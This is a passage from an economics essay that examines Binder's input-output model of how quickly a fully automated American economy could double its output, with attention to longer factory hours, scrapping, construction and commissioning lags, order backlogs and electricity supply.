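| Free labour, current hours | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, current hours | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, emergency utilisation | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The cost of robots and computing adds only a few months. Running factories for longer hours saves about two years, both by raising the growth rate and by getting more out of existing factories from the first day. These figures assume that new capital starts work as soon as it is paid for. With plausible construction lags, the first doubling at emergency utilisation takes about four years instead of 2.4. In a later essay, Binder's summary is that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another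 two.

In all three scenarios, growth speeds up as the mix of industries changes. At current hours with free labour, the first three doublings take 4.1, 1.7 and 1.4 years. An economy already in the maximum-growth mix would double every 1.2 years, so the third doubling is still a little slower than the limit.

Adding households to the previous section's machinery and power economy reproduces this pattern. A dollar of machine output a year still requires $1 of machines and $0.20 of power, and a dollar of power requires $3 of machines. Suppose factories make $10 billion of machines a year and use $2 billion of power, while households use a constant $38 billion of power. All new machines go to factories and the power stations that supply them. Machine output then grows at 0.625 a year from the start and doubles every 1.1 years. Total power grows more slowly at first because factories use only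 a twentieth of it. For total power to double from $40 billion to $80 billion, factories' use must rise from $2 billion to $42 billion. Machine output must therefore grow 21-fold, which takes 4.9 years. The next two doublings of total power take 1.7 and 1.3 years.

Power is slow to double at first because nearly all of it goes to households whose demand is not growing. It speeds up once factories become the main customers, even though the power stations themselves do not change. The planner's aim also makes little difference in this example. A planner who wanted power to double as early as possible would build machine factories for the first 3.3 years and then only power stations, and power would double after 4.3 years instead of 4.9.

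Binder concludes that, with 2017 production methods, energy production cannot double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvests everything beyond today's consumption. If redesigned methods raised the maximum growth rate as much as the third part of his series suggests, the first doubling would also come sooner, but Binder does not calculate how much sooner in this model.

### Why machinery and metals double in months

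Machinery and primary metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and electricity takes years. Doubling within months is faster than the maximum growth rate, at which everything doubles in a year or more. An industry can exceed that rate for a while if other industries already produce the inputs it needs and can redirect them to it.

In the small example, factories could double their output in eight months if they had spare power, because they would not have to share new machines with the power stations. Similarly, in the American tables, the planner stops adding shops, offices and houses, which frees builders, steel and equipment for machine factories.

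Machinery is 1.1% of American output. If machine factories needed as much capital as the steel mill in the background section, $1.50 for each dollar of yearly output, doubling them would require capital worth 1.65% of a year's output. Spending on structures, equipment and housing is about 13% of GDP, or around 7% of output, which is nearly twice as large as GDP because it also counts the goods that industries sell to one another. By this rough calculation, all of that spending would pay for the doubling in about three months. The planner could redirect only part of it, because much of it replaces worn-out capital and because builders cannot supply the machine tools.

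To reach the maximum-growth mix, machinery and primary metals have to grow far more than the economy as a whole. The planner expands them first because they make what other industries need in order to expand. Doubling a large, capital-intensive industry like electricity takes far more investment, and the planner has less reason to do it quickly.

Cheaper energy would not remove the limit on growth. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sets every industry's energy inputs to zero and finds that the maximum growth rate rises from 1.15 to about 1.5, with machine tools, steel and the other capital goods then limiting growth. This calculation covers the maximum rate, not the transition, but the same industries would probably also slow the transition in an economy that could expand its power supply quickly.

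### What the planner knows

The 71-industry model assumes a planner who knows from the first day how much steel, copper wire and generating capacity the economy will need in every later month, and who starts building early enough for each to be ready on time. Real investors would have to guess these needs. A steelmaker would be asked to build mills to supply machine factories that did not yet exist, while the owners of those planned factories waited to see whether steel would be available.

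Prices would partly replace the planner. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so that prices of physical goods rise at first and underused factories increase production. But high prices are better at revealing existing shortages than ones that will appear in three years, and most of the important shortages are of the latter kind in an economy where machine output has to grow 21-fold in five years. A reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested the computer memory market as an example of such a squeeze.

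If a quarter of new machines in the machinery and power economy went by mistake to places where they were useless, machine output would grow at 0.47 a year instead of 0.625, and power would take 6.5 years to double instead of 4.9. Errors of that size would lengthen the transition but otherwise leave it much the same. Errors concentrated in one essential input would do more damage, because everything that depended on it would stand idle.

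The planner also wants growth more than people are likely to. Another reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day, and argued that as long as people remain in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things. The replies compared the process to building automated factories on an alien planet, where what the inhabitants want makes no difference, and mentioned arms races and grand ideological projects as possible reasons to keep building. The reader thought these scenarios were very particular and did not see why they would be the normal course of events.

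The turnpike theorem implies that people who want a great deal of consumption in ten years should build machine factories now, but this depends on their being willing to wait. At emergency utilisation, holding consumption at today's level means investing more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth, and Binder does not expect any real economy to keep this up for that long. The times in the table are therefore close to a lower limit for the methods the model allows.

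### Full automation on the first day

The calculations assume that machines can already do every job, but the number of robots in the model starts near zero and takes some years to reach tens of millions. Until then, people must keep staffing today's factories while robots work mostly in the new ones. This is not a problem in the scenarios with current hours. At emergency utilisation, however, factories run around the clock from the start, so people must work the night shifts until there are robots to do it. Binder thinks it plausible that more people would move into factory work during the boom, but unless they did so almost immediately, the 2.4-year figure is too short even without construction lags.

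Forethought instead expects the shift to begin with AI systems directing human workers, before there are many robots. Davidson and Hadshar think that this alone could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In Binder's model, with full automation, electricity output takes between 4.9 and 7.7 years to reach eight times today's level. These estimates are compatible only if AI direction gets several times more output from existing equipment or finds methods that need much less of it. Binder's model excludes both possibilities because its recipes are fixed. He estimates substantial gains from better management and redesigned production, but they are far below tenfold. AI-directed human work could still shorten the transition if it came first and expanded the right industries.

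Many economists expect automation to be so gradual that the shift would have no clear starting day. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces their disagreement with AI optimists to hard-to-automate "weak links". It discusses a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable after 2100. If these economists are right, industries would have decades to adjust, and it would make little difference whether they needed three years or six. The length of the transition matters most if automation arrives faster than factories can be built.

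### The starting mix

Binder leaves out two effects of starting from today's economy because estimating them would take assumptions at least as uncertain as the construction lags. Investors might take time to redirect their money, and builders would need time to learn automated construction, which would delay the first doubling. But an economy on the verge of full automation would probably already have shifted towards automated equipment and capital goods, which would bring the doubling forward.

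Feldman's model suggests how much the starting mix could matter. If machines were initially 20% of output instead of 10%, the first doubling would take 2.7 years instead of 3.6. If they were only 5%, it would take 4.6 years. Doubling the initial size of the machine industry thus shortens the first doubling by about a year, but the transition would still take years rather than months. Binder's model starts from the economy of 2017, the year of its tables, so it leaves out any shift since then towards data centres and power equipment.

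The same reasoning suggests that countries would differ more in the transition than in their maximum growth rates. Germany's large machinery industry, for example, does not raise its maximum rate but would give it a head start in the transition. Binder has modelled the transition only for the United States. Asked about China in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he guessed that growth would be somewhat faster there because production uses more labour. A big capital-goods industry would be a separate advantage.

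Trade could also change how fast a single country makes the shift. The model lets the United States keep importing machinery at its 2017 level but not import more. The country could expand faster than the model allows if others were willing to sell it more machinery. But if they were going through the same transition, they would want their machines for themselves, and the United States might find it hard to keep up even its 2017 imports.

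### Shortages inside broad industries

Grouping the economy into 71 industries instead of 398 lowers the maximum growth rate only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.57 with free labour and from 0.79 to 0.71 at emergency utilisation with robots and computing at their expected cost. This is good evidence that broad averages introduce little error once every industry has reached its right size. It is much weaker evidence about the transition, which depends on how much of each particular product the economy can make on the first day.

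Suppose $9 billion of the $10 billion of machines in Feldman's economy are harvesters and only $1 billion are machine tools that can equip a factory. In a table with a single row for machinery, all $10 billion would be treated as useful, and the predicted time to the first doubling would be 3.6 years. If the harvester plants could make nothing else, the doubling would actually take 6.9 years. The error is largest for products that make up a small part of their row but that the growing economy needs in large amounts.

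Readers of Binder's series have argued about whether computer chips would be a bottleneck. One commenter had thought that doubling the production of advanced semiconductors was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, though unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Replying as djbinder, Binder distinguished between the growth rate possible starting from today's equipment and the rate possible with equipment chosen for the purpose. He saw no chip bottleneck in the second case, since chips are a small part of the capital required and a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He also doubted that chips would limit the transition from today's equipment, but was less sure. He had not investigated it in detail and wrote that a chip shortage might be hidden within a larger sector.

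The commenter was not persuaded. They thought the answer depended on whether very large amounts of money could speed up the expansion of an unusually complex industry, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they were not at the first. Another reader suggested considering the most advanced chips separately, because it might be hard to make many more of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, but quite feasible to make more of the older kinds of chip.

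Binder's point about lead times is sound for an economy that already has a large chip industry. For the transition, the argument is partly circular, because the extra chip factories would themselves need lithography machines from a supplier with limited capacity. The 71-industry model cannot be used to settle the question, since it has no separate row for those machines or for advanced chips. Such gaps probably make the calculated times too short. How much too short depends on how easily a plant that makes one kind of machine can switch to making another.

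## Using existing factories harder and converting them

An economy short of machines can run its factories for longer hours, convert or scrap plants that make the wrong things, and move office workers into workshops. Longer hours matter most. In Binder's model, they shorten the first doubling of utilities by about two years, because they raise output from machine shops and power stations that already make the right products. Scrapping saves a few months at best. Moving people could add a great deal, but much of the gain would come from staffing the extra hours.

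### Running for longer hours

Estimates of how much harder factories could run come from their managers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*, the bureau asks managers at about 7,500 plants each quarter what their plants produced, what they could produce at full capacity, and what they could produce in a national emergency. Full capacity is the most a plant could make under normal operating conditions, while for the emergency figure managers ignore limits on hours and shifts. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, co-sponsors the survey to learn whether industry could meet demand in an emergency. Managers are allowed to give careful estimates, and those whose plants make several products base the figure on the most expensive one.

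Factories could produce more even without night shifts. American manufacturing ran at 75.8% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve data in FRED's *Capacity Utilization* (2026). The average since 1972 is 78.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). Capacity here means what a plant could sustain on a realistic work schedule, so running at full capacity would raise output by about a third. Spare capacity varies by industry. In late 2005, machinery makers were at 67% of full production and primary metals at 79%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

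In Binder's model, running every industry at emergency utilisation instead of its current hours cuts the time utilities take to first double from 4.3 years to 2.4. The faster growth rate alone would cut it to 3.2 years. The rest of the saving comes from existing equipment producing more from the first day.

The small machinery and power economy from the previous section needed 4.9 years to double its power output. Suppose longer hours get a third more out of every factory and power station. The growth rate rises from 0.625 to 0.83, which alone would cut the doubling time to 3.7 years. The existing power stations can also make $53 billion of power a year instead of $40 billion, while households still use $38 billion. For the first 1.3 years, every new machine can therefore go to factories, which run on the spare power. With both effects, power output doubles in 2.5 years.

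The Census Bureau's survey covers only manufacturing and publishing, so Binder used other figures for the rest of the economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts mines at 85% of capacity and utilities at 73%, and uses average working weeks of 46 hours in mining and 40 in construction. The mining figure is weak evidence of how long mines operate, because it measures hours per employee, and a mine whose miners each work 46 hours may already run two or three shifts.

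An older study suggests that Binder's emergency figures are not too high for manufacturing. Belzer, Serot and Kellogg (1991), in *Estimates of Emergency Operating Capacity in U.S. Manufacturing and Nonmanufacturing Industries*, calculated how much 446 industries could produce if they ran around the clock. They subtracted 8 hours for maintenance, or 15 in food plants, from the 168 hours in a week, and assumed that workers would produce 5% less in the hours beyond 110 because night work is tiring. A plant that normally runs 80 hours a week at capacity would then get the equivalent of 157.5 hours and could produce almost twice as much. The average gain across all the industries was between 59% and 69%. In Binder's free-labour case, the similar step from full production to emergency utilisation raises the maximum growth rate by only a tenth, although that figure covers the whole economy.

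The gain would vary widely between industries. Steel mills, oil refineries and chemical plants already run day and night, so Belzer and colleagues estimate that they have almost no room to run longer, while some other industries could triple their output. Longer hours would therefore increase the output of machinery more than the output of the metals needed to make it. Managers also estimate capacity for one plant at a time, assuming that they can get materials and workers. If every plant tried to expand at once, many could not get them. Binder's model accounts for shortages of materials, at least between broad industries, but it assumes that labour is available.

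Maintenance and wear would offset little of this gain. In 1990, Belzer and colleagues telephoned 35 plants in Washington State and asked what would stop them from running continuously for six months to a year. Respondents at the 18 metal and machinery plants expected to lose 7 to 9 hours a week on average, about 5% of the time. Many respondents had seen their plants run this way, though some doubted that their older equipment could withstand it. Running plants harder wears out moving parts faster, but buildings and pipelines decay at about the same rate whether or not they are used. Even if all wear rose in line with output, growth would slow only slightly, adding about a month to the 2.4 years.

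Getting started would probably cause more delay than wear on the machines. Belzer and colleagues phased in emergency production over up to a year, because firms have to hire workers and order materials first. By contrast, Binder's planner has the extra output from the first day.

### Scrapping and conversion

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, mostly in industries that are larger than fast growth requires, such as housing, shops, offices and health care. In one version of the 71-industry model, Binder lets the planner demolish this capital and use its components elsewhere. The recovery fraction is the share of the components' value that survives.

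Suppose the planner scraps a $10 million factory made up of $4 million of construction, $5 million of machinery and $1 million of electronics. With a recovery fraction of one half, the economy gets back $2 million of construction, $2.5 million of machinery and $0.5 million of electronics to put into new plants. The model treats these as equal to new output from the same industries. This overstates the value of the recovered construction, since a builder can't turn half of a demolished office block into part of a foundry worth the same amount.

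Even with an unrealistically high recovery fraction, scrapping brings the doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most, because most capital produces things that people consume and the planner has to keep consumption at today's level. Binder's scrapping calculation assumes emergency utilisation, so this result already includes the gain from longer hours. A shoe factory that ran all night, for example, could meet the same demand with fewer machines.

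The other obstacle is that surplus capital such as housing consists largely of construction and contains very little machinery, so demolishing it would not increase the supply of lathes. Binder finds that putting off purchases of cars and refrigerators to free the factories that make them also has a negligible effect, since durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied what happened to the equipment from three aerospace plants in southern California that wound down in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War cut military orders. They traced the buyers of more than 20,000 lots, which sold for $18.7 million in total. For 127 pieces of equipment from one plant, they also knew the original price, the year of purchase and any later rebuilding. They adjusted the original prices for inflation and age, then compared them with what buyers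 paid.

The equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, adjusted for age. More specialised equipment lost more value.

| Equipment | Estimated loss if resold immediately after purchase |
|---|---|
| Forklifts | 41% |
| Machine tools | 62% |
| Measuring instruments | 62% |
| Profilers (very large machines for cutting aircraft parts) | 83% |

Other aerospace firms bought about a quarter of the equipment by value and paid roughly 40% more than outsiders did for comparable items. Outsiders paid less because they had less use for the equipment's specialized capabilities. One wind tunnel, for example, could produce winds of 270 miles an hour, but its new owner rented it to customers such as designers of bicycle helmets, most of whom needed only low speeds. Ramey and Shapiro also report that aerospace equipment is unusually easy to sell to other industries. An auction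 expert rated it ten out of ten on this measure and steel-making equipment two.

These discounts probably overstate the loss from moving machine tools during an industrial boom. The plants were selling while their whole industry was shrinking, and a lathe that sells for 38% of its cost may still cut as much metal as a new one. The economist Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation for Ramey and Shapiro on used airliners sold while air travel was growing, and found no significant discount beyond the effect of ageing. Some of the aerospace machines were nearly 50 years old and sold for a large fraction of their original price, because other manufacturers wanted them and nobody made them any more. If machine tools were in very short supply, more used equipment would hold its price this well.

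Higher prices would have less effect on buildings. Neither of the two aerospace plants for which the fate of the buildings was known sold any of them. Owners of old plants often demolish the buildings because removing asbestos and meeting other environmental standards would cost more than the buildings would sell for.

The aerospace equipment was also underused for a long time before it was sold. At the plant with the best records, production fell by about three quarters over four years before the owner decided to close, and the sales began 13 months after that decision. One plant had earlier operated at very low levels for almost a decade without selling its machines. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been sensible, since an owner who sells at such a discount has to buy new machines at full price if demand recovers. A boom would shorten the wait by raising the price of used machines,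 but before selling, owners would still need to be confident that their old business was not coming back.

An owner can also keep the building and replace the equipment inside. Ford is doing this at its assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to make electric pickup trucks instead of petrol cars. Electrek reported in 2025 that a union leader expected the work to take "upwards of 10 months", during which about 2,300 workers would be temporarily laid off. The plant closed in mid-December 2025 (Kothari, 2025, *Ford’s Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation*). By late August 2026 the overhaul was on schedule but unfinished, with the first prototypes due in early 2027 (Alvarez, 2026, *Ford's $2 billion Louisville plant overhaul on track*). At least a year will therefore pass between the last old car and the first new prototype, about as long as many firms take to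 build a new factory.

Ford emptied its Louisville plant and is spending $2 billion to convert it. Much of that presumably pays for new equipment, so conversion saves construction work but still needs the machinery that a fast-growing economy would be short of. Louisville is also a fairly easy case, because the plant will still make vehicles. Carmakers made a bigger change in the Second World War, when they switched to making weapons.

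### AI-directed human labour

Workers can change jobs without the physical conversion that factories need, and AI might make them more productive before there are many robots. Forethought describes a stage in which workers wear phones or other sensors so that AI systems can watch them work and advise them. The same systems would use the data to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage requires only advances in AI's cognitive abilities, so it could begin before full automation.

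Forethought's rough estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output comes from multiplying three factors and rounding down from 12. Raising most workers to the level of the best would double output, since studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Raising most firms to the level of the best would triple it. Moving large numbers of office workers, no longer needed for mental work, into manual jobs would double it again.

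Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that output rises in proportion to labour, even though the extra workers would share the same machines. A standard correction is to assume that labour accounts for two thirds of the value of output and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is one. Doubling labour then multiplies output by 2 to the power of two thirds, or about 1.6.

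The factor for better-run firms also looks high beside the 50% advantage that Binder reports for plants at the 90th percentile.

| Source of extra output | Forethought's factor | With the same machines and a smaller management gain |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.6 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 |
| All together | about 10 | about 4 |

If machines and workers are harder to substitute than this, with an elasticity of one half, the total falls to about 3. That would still be a very large gain, and Forethought allows for the possibility that AI makes workers more productive than today's best. But even the lower figures depend on every plant matching the best tenth and on advice alone doubling an average worker's productivity.

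The correction is too large for a plant that now stands idle at night. Extra workers could come in at night and would not have to share machines with the day shift, so doubling the workforce could come close to doubling output. This is the same gain that emergency utilisation provides, so it should be counted only once.

How easily people could move is less certain. Ramey and Shapiro cite a RAND study of workers employed in California's aerospace industry in early 1989. Those who left their firms and were then employed in the state every quarter earned 4% to 5% less on average than before, and one in four lost 15% or more. These losses are much smaller than the 72% on equipment, which suggests that people are easier to redeploy than machines. But the figures leave out people who spent time without work or moved to another state. They also measure pay, not occupation, so a machinist who went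 from aircraft to car parts counts the same as one who retrained as an electrician.

Forethought's third factor would be harder to achieve because it requires doubling the manual workforce, mostly with people from offices. AI advice might shorten their training, and losing their office jobs would give them a strong reason to switch, but aerospace workers' pay is little guide to how long it would take millions of people to do so.

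Extending hours only in the industries that matter most would require far fewer people. Machinery, metals, construction, electronics and vehicles together make up about a tenth of American output. If they employ a similar share of workers, doubling their crews would mean moving about one worker in ten into these industries. Doubling crews in machinery and metals alone would require moving about one in forty.

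## Construction and installation delays

Longer hours get more output from existing buildings, but a fast-growing economy would need mostly new ones. New capital produces nothing until it is built, installed and tested. In Binder's model of the transition, a half-year delay on all new capital postpones the first doubling of utilities by about 1.7 years.

### Why waiting costs more when growth is fast

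If an economy grows at 3% a year, a factory that takes two years to build opens in an economy 6% larger than when construction began. If output instead doubles in those two years, the factories opening now were started when the economy could build only half as many.

Suppose that each machine can build *a* new machines a year and the economy reinvests everything. Without a delay, the stock of machines grows at the rate *a*. With a construction lag of *L* years, the machines that start work today come from the output of *L* years ago. If the stock grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(*gL*). Growth is therefore *a* divided by that factor, or

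*g* × exp(*gL*) = *a*.

This is easiest to solve by trial and error. If *a* is 0.79, Binder's maximum growth rate at emergency utilisation, and *L* is half a year, the solution is a growth rate of 0.59, because the economy then grows 1.34-fold during the lag and 0.59 × 1.34 is 0.79.

| Construction lag | Growth rate if 0.79 without a lag | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate if 1.58 without a lag |
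|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.58 |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 | 0.32 |

A lag much shorter than the doubling time slows growth only slightly. A one-month lag, for example, lowers a growth rate of 0.79 by about 0.05. Once the lag is as long as the doubling time, it largely determines the growth rate. The equation can also be written as *g* = ln(*a*/*g*)/*L*, which shows that more productive machines raise growth only through a logarithm. Doubling *a* raises growth by 65% with a half-year lag, but by only 34% with a five-year lag.

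Faster-growing economies also lose a larger share of their growth rate to the same delay. A half-year delay cuts a growth rate of 0.79 per year by a quarter and a rate of 1.58 per year by almost two-fifths. The redesigned production methods in the third part of Binder's series would therefore lose much of their advantage unless construction sped up too.

### Delays in Binder's model

Binder applies the same reasoning to the full input-output table in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He multiplies the amount of each capital good that industries need by exp(*gL*), using one lag for buildings and another for equipment. Since the multiplier depends on the growth rate, he starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the rate stops changing. These are the results at emergency utilisation, with robots and computing at their expected cost:

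| Equipment lag | No lag for buildings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Equipment makes up about half the capital's value, so late machines slow growth at least as much as late buildings do. Even in the slowest case, output doubles in 1.5 years. This supports Binder's later statement that the economy would still double in "well under two years" with delays included, at least after it has reached the right mix of industries.

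Delays do more damage during the transition. Binder puts the same lag on all new capital and assumes that no useful plants are under construction on the first day. At emergency utilisation, he finds:

| Lag on all new capital | Years until utilities double, reinvesting everything beyond today's consumption | Years until they double, 50% savings rate | Years until they quadruple, 50% savings rate |
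|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 5.8 | 8.4 |

In the small machinery and power economy, a half-year construction lag delays the doubling of total power by 1.8 years, from 4.9 years to 6.7. Machine output has to grow 21-fold, or through 4.4 doublings, before total power doubles. The lag lengthens each of those doublings from 1.1 years to 1.4, and growth also starts late because nothing new opens for the first six months.

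### Building time and average lag

The lag in these calculations is shorter than the time it takes to build a factory. If construction takes a year and builders use materials at a steady pace, the foundations sit idle for a year and the last pipes for almost no time, so the average dollar of capital is idle for six months. A half-year lag therefore corresponds to factories that take about a year to build, and a one-year lag to factories that take two.

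This halving does not apply to commissioning, the period of testing and adjustment after installation, because all the capital is already in place when it begins. A year of construction followed by six months of commissioning therefore gives an average lag of one year, with six months from each stage.

Installing expensive equipment near the end of construction shortens the average lag between spending and completion. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a large data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If builders spent the other $14 billion evenly over 18 months and installed the hardware in the last three, the average lag would be about four months, compared with nine if all the spending were spread evenly.

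For the transition, Binder suggests an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, based on half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. The average of those two figures, weighted by value, is 0.3 years. His estimate of about four years for the first doubling uses 0.5 years, the cautious end of his range. How cautious that is depends on how long factories take to build.

### Measured building times

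Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) attributes the figure to China's Xinhua news agency, which counted 168 working days between the permits and the electricity connection. At five working days a week, that is nearly eight months. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) says the factory took ten months to go from groundbreaking in January 2019 to being ready for production in October.

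Tesla's Shanghai factory took about 18 months to go from government approval to the planned start of customer deliveries. Shanghai's government approved the project in July 2018 and Tesla leased the land in October, according to Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai*. By August 2019, the main assembly building was nearly complete and crews were installing equipment. Trial production had begun by October, but the government did not grant a manufacturing licence until November (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Secures Manufacturing License for Gigafactory 3*, 2019). Tesla handed the first 15 cars to employees on 30 December and planned to start customer deliveries in January 2020 (Fortune, *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai*, 2019).

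Output was still low at that point. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted at least 1,000 cars a week by the end of 2019, about a third of the plant's capacity of 150,000 a year. In Binder's model, new capital is fully productive from its first day, so the model leaves out this gradual increase in output.

Tesla's next Shanghai factory, which makes large batteries for power grids, produced its first unit nine months after construction began in May 2024, according to *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, a page from Lin-gang Special Area, the district where both plants stand. The district had expected the building work to take seven of those months.

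These projects are unusually fast. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 months at best with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries. On Binder's figures, with half of output reinvested, increasing construction time from one year to two lengthens the first doubling of utilities from 4.3 years to 5.8.

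Chip plants take longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about two years and eight months.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that data centres designed for about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, take between just over a year and 3.6 years from construction to operation. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the fastest projected schedule, with a target of reaching a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Data centres open in stages, as Epoch AI notes, so the first halls can run while builders finish the rest. The average lag is therefore shorter than the time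 needed to complete the whole site.

### What automation could shorten

Permits delay a project before it has used much steel or concrete. In steady growth this delay would hardly matter, because firms could apply years ahead. In a transition, few firms would have already applied for the factories they suddenly wanted, so the first factories would have to wait. Waiting for a licence after construction is worse, because the finished factory sits idle.

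Binder excludes all regulatory time when he estimates the shortest possible delays. AI could prepare and check applications quickly, but approval also depends on politics. Ivan Su, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the speed of Tesla's land purchase and state bank loans suggested strong support from Beijing. In Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI is developing a data centre, the authorities have banned any future ones, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

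Construction itself has the most room to speed up. Robots could work through the night, and factories could make large sections of a building while other crews prepared the site. Binder thinks this could reduce construction to between three and six months. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach its design strength, and the heat-resistant lining of a furnace must dry slowly or it cracks. Crews can do other work during these steps, so they fit within a six-month schedule, but they prevent construction from finishing in a matter of days.

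Making the equipment takes from weeks to a year. Binder uses build times of three months for a large power transformer, 9 to 12 months for an aircraft and a year for a ship. Round-the-clock work would shorten these times, although much of the work has to happen in sequence.

Commissioning is harder to predict. Binder adds time for it in 19 industries, including metals, chemicals, cement, chips and electric power, and assumes that AI would cut it to about a third. In a chip plant, engineers adjust hundreds of steps until enough chips work. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc that carries the chips, spends about 90 days in production, so the full effect of an early change can take three months to appear. AI might need fewer attempts, but each would still take time. The assumed reduction is plausible for plants that copy an existing design but much less certain for the first plant of a new kind.

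Today's record construction times also come from single projects that had priority for builders and equipment. Denain and Rivière estimate that a Tesla-sized factory takes about 2,000 people to build, which Shanghai could easily supply. A transition would involve thousands of such sites at once, and construction would have to grow to about four times its present share of output. Until it did, many projects would have to wait for workers and equipment.

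### When an order backlog slows growth

Binder bases his equipment lags on how long each item takes to make and leaves out the time that orders spend waiting. He argues that multi-year backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers reflect the length of the queue. This is right for steady growth, because buyers can order ahead. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year, each in three months, and has 300 orders waiting. A new customer waits three years, but a power company that orders three years ahead and times the rest of its power station to match ties up no extra steel or copper during the wait. If it finishes the rest of the station first, the station stands idle until the transformer arrives, and that delay adds to the construction lag.

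Customers get no such warning of a transition. Suppose orders jump to 200 a year and the factory needs two years to double its capacity. By then the backlog has grown from 300 to 500, and a new customer waits two and a half years, although output has doubled. The length of the queue is therefore a poor measure of how fast supply is growing. The limit is the two years the factory needs to expand, which could lengthen if the makers of its winding machines and special steel have to expand first.

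The AI boom produced a shortage of this kind in 2023. According to the consultancy McKinsey, only TSMC could join Nvidia's H100 chips to their memory at large scale, and it had too little capacity to meet demand. Buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for a server. Total supply could not rise until TSMC had built more capacity, so ordering earlier could only have changed who got the servers first.

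Binder's transition model already includes part of this limit, because no industry in it can produce more than its installed capacity. Adding today's waiting times to the construction lags would therefore count the same shortage twice. But the model's industries are broad enough to hide shortages of single products, such as transformers, which are grouped with refrigerators and light bulbs. Leaving out the backlog for such products makes the transition look faster than it would be, and several of them, including gas turbines and large transformers, are essential to expanding the power supply.

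## Electricity and fuel

Electricity takes longer to double in Binder's transition model than any other industry that growth depends on, about four years with construction lags.

### Why power is slow to expand

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives today's electricity supply a capital-output ratio of 7.6, about five times the steel mill's. At that ratio, doubling an industry the size of machinery, which is 1.1% of American output, would take capital worth more than 8% of a year's output. The country spends only about 7% of its output each year on all structures, equipment and housing. Electricity is a larger industry than machinery, so doubling it would take even more capital.

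Every growing industry needs power, so the planner must build power stations alongside factories. Households could speed this up by using less power. In the small machinery-and-power economy, factories start with a twentieth of the power, so if households gave up a tenth of theirs, factories could almost triple their output before they needed a new power station. They would reach that output in 1.1 years instead of 1.7, and total power would double half a year sooner. Binder's model excludes this because it holds household consumption at today's level.

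Binder uses utilities to represent the whole economy. This understates industrial growth over the first doubling, because machine output has grown far more than power by then. Later, when factories are the main customers for electricity, the two grow together. Doublings of electricity are therefore a fair guide to growth while production methods stay fixed, but they would overstate it in an economy that was also giving up oil and gas. Binder estimates that switching American industries from burning fuel to using electricity would raise electricity demand by 42% without adding any machines.

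### Growth on fossil fuels, solar and nuclear power

The transition times all assume the 2017 energy mix, which relies mostly on fossil fuels. To find out how an economy would grow without them, Binder replaces the whole power industry with one technology at a time. Other industries use electricity instead of fuel. One unit of electricity replaces three of fuel because electric motors waste much less energy than engines.

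The costs come from the "moderate" projections that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, an American government laboratory, published in 2024. Binder divides each technology's cost among the industries that would supply it, so that wind towers, for example, count as primary metals. These are the maximum growth rates at emergency utilisation, with robots and computing at their expected cost and no construction lags:

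| Energy system | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
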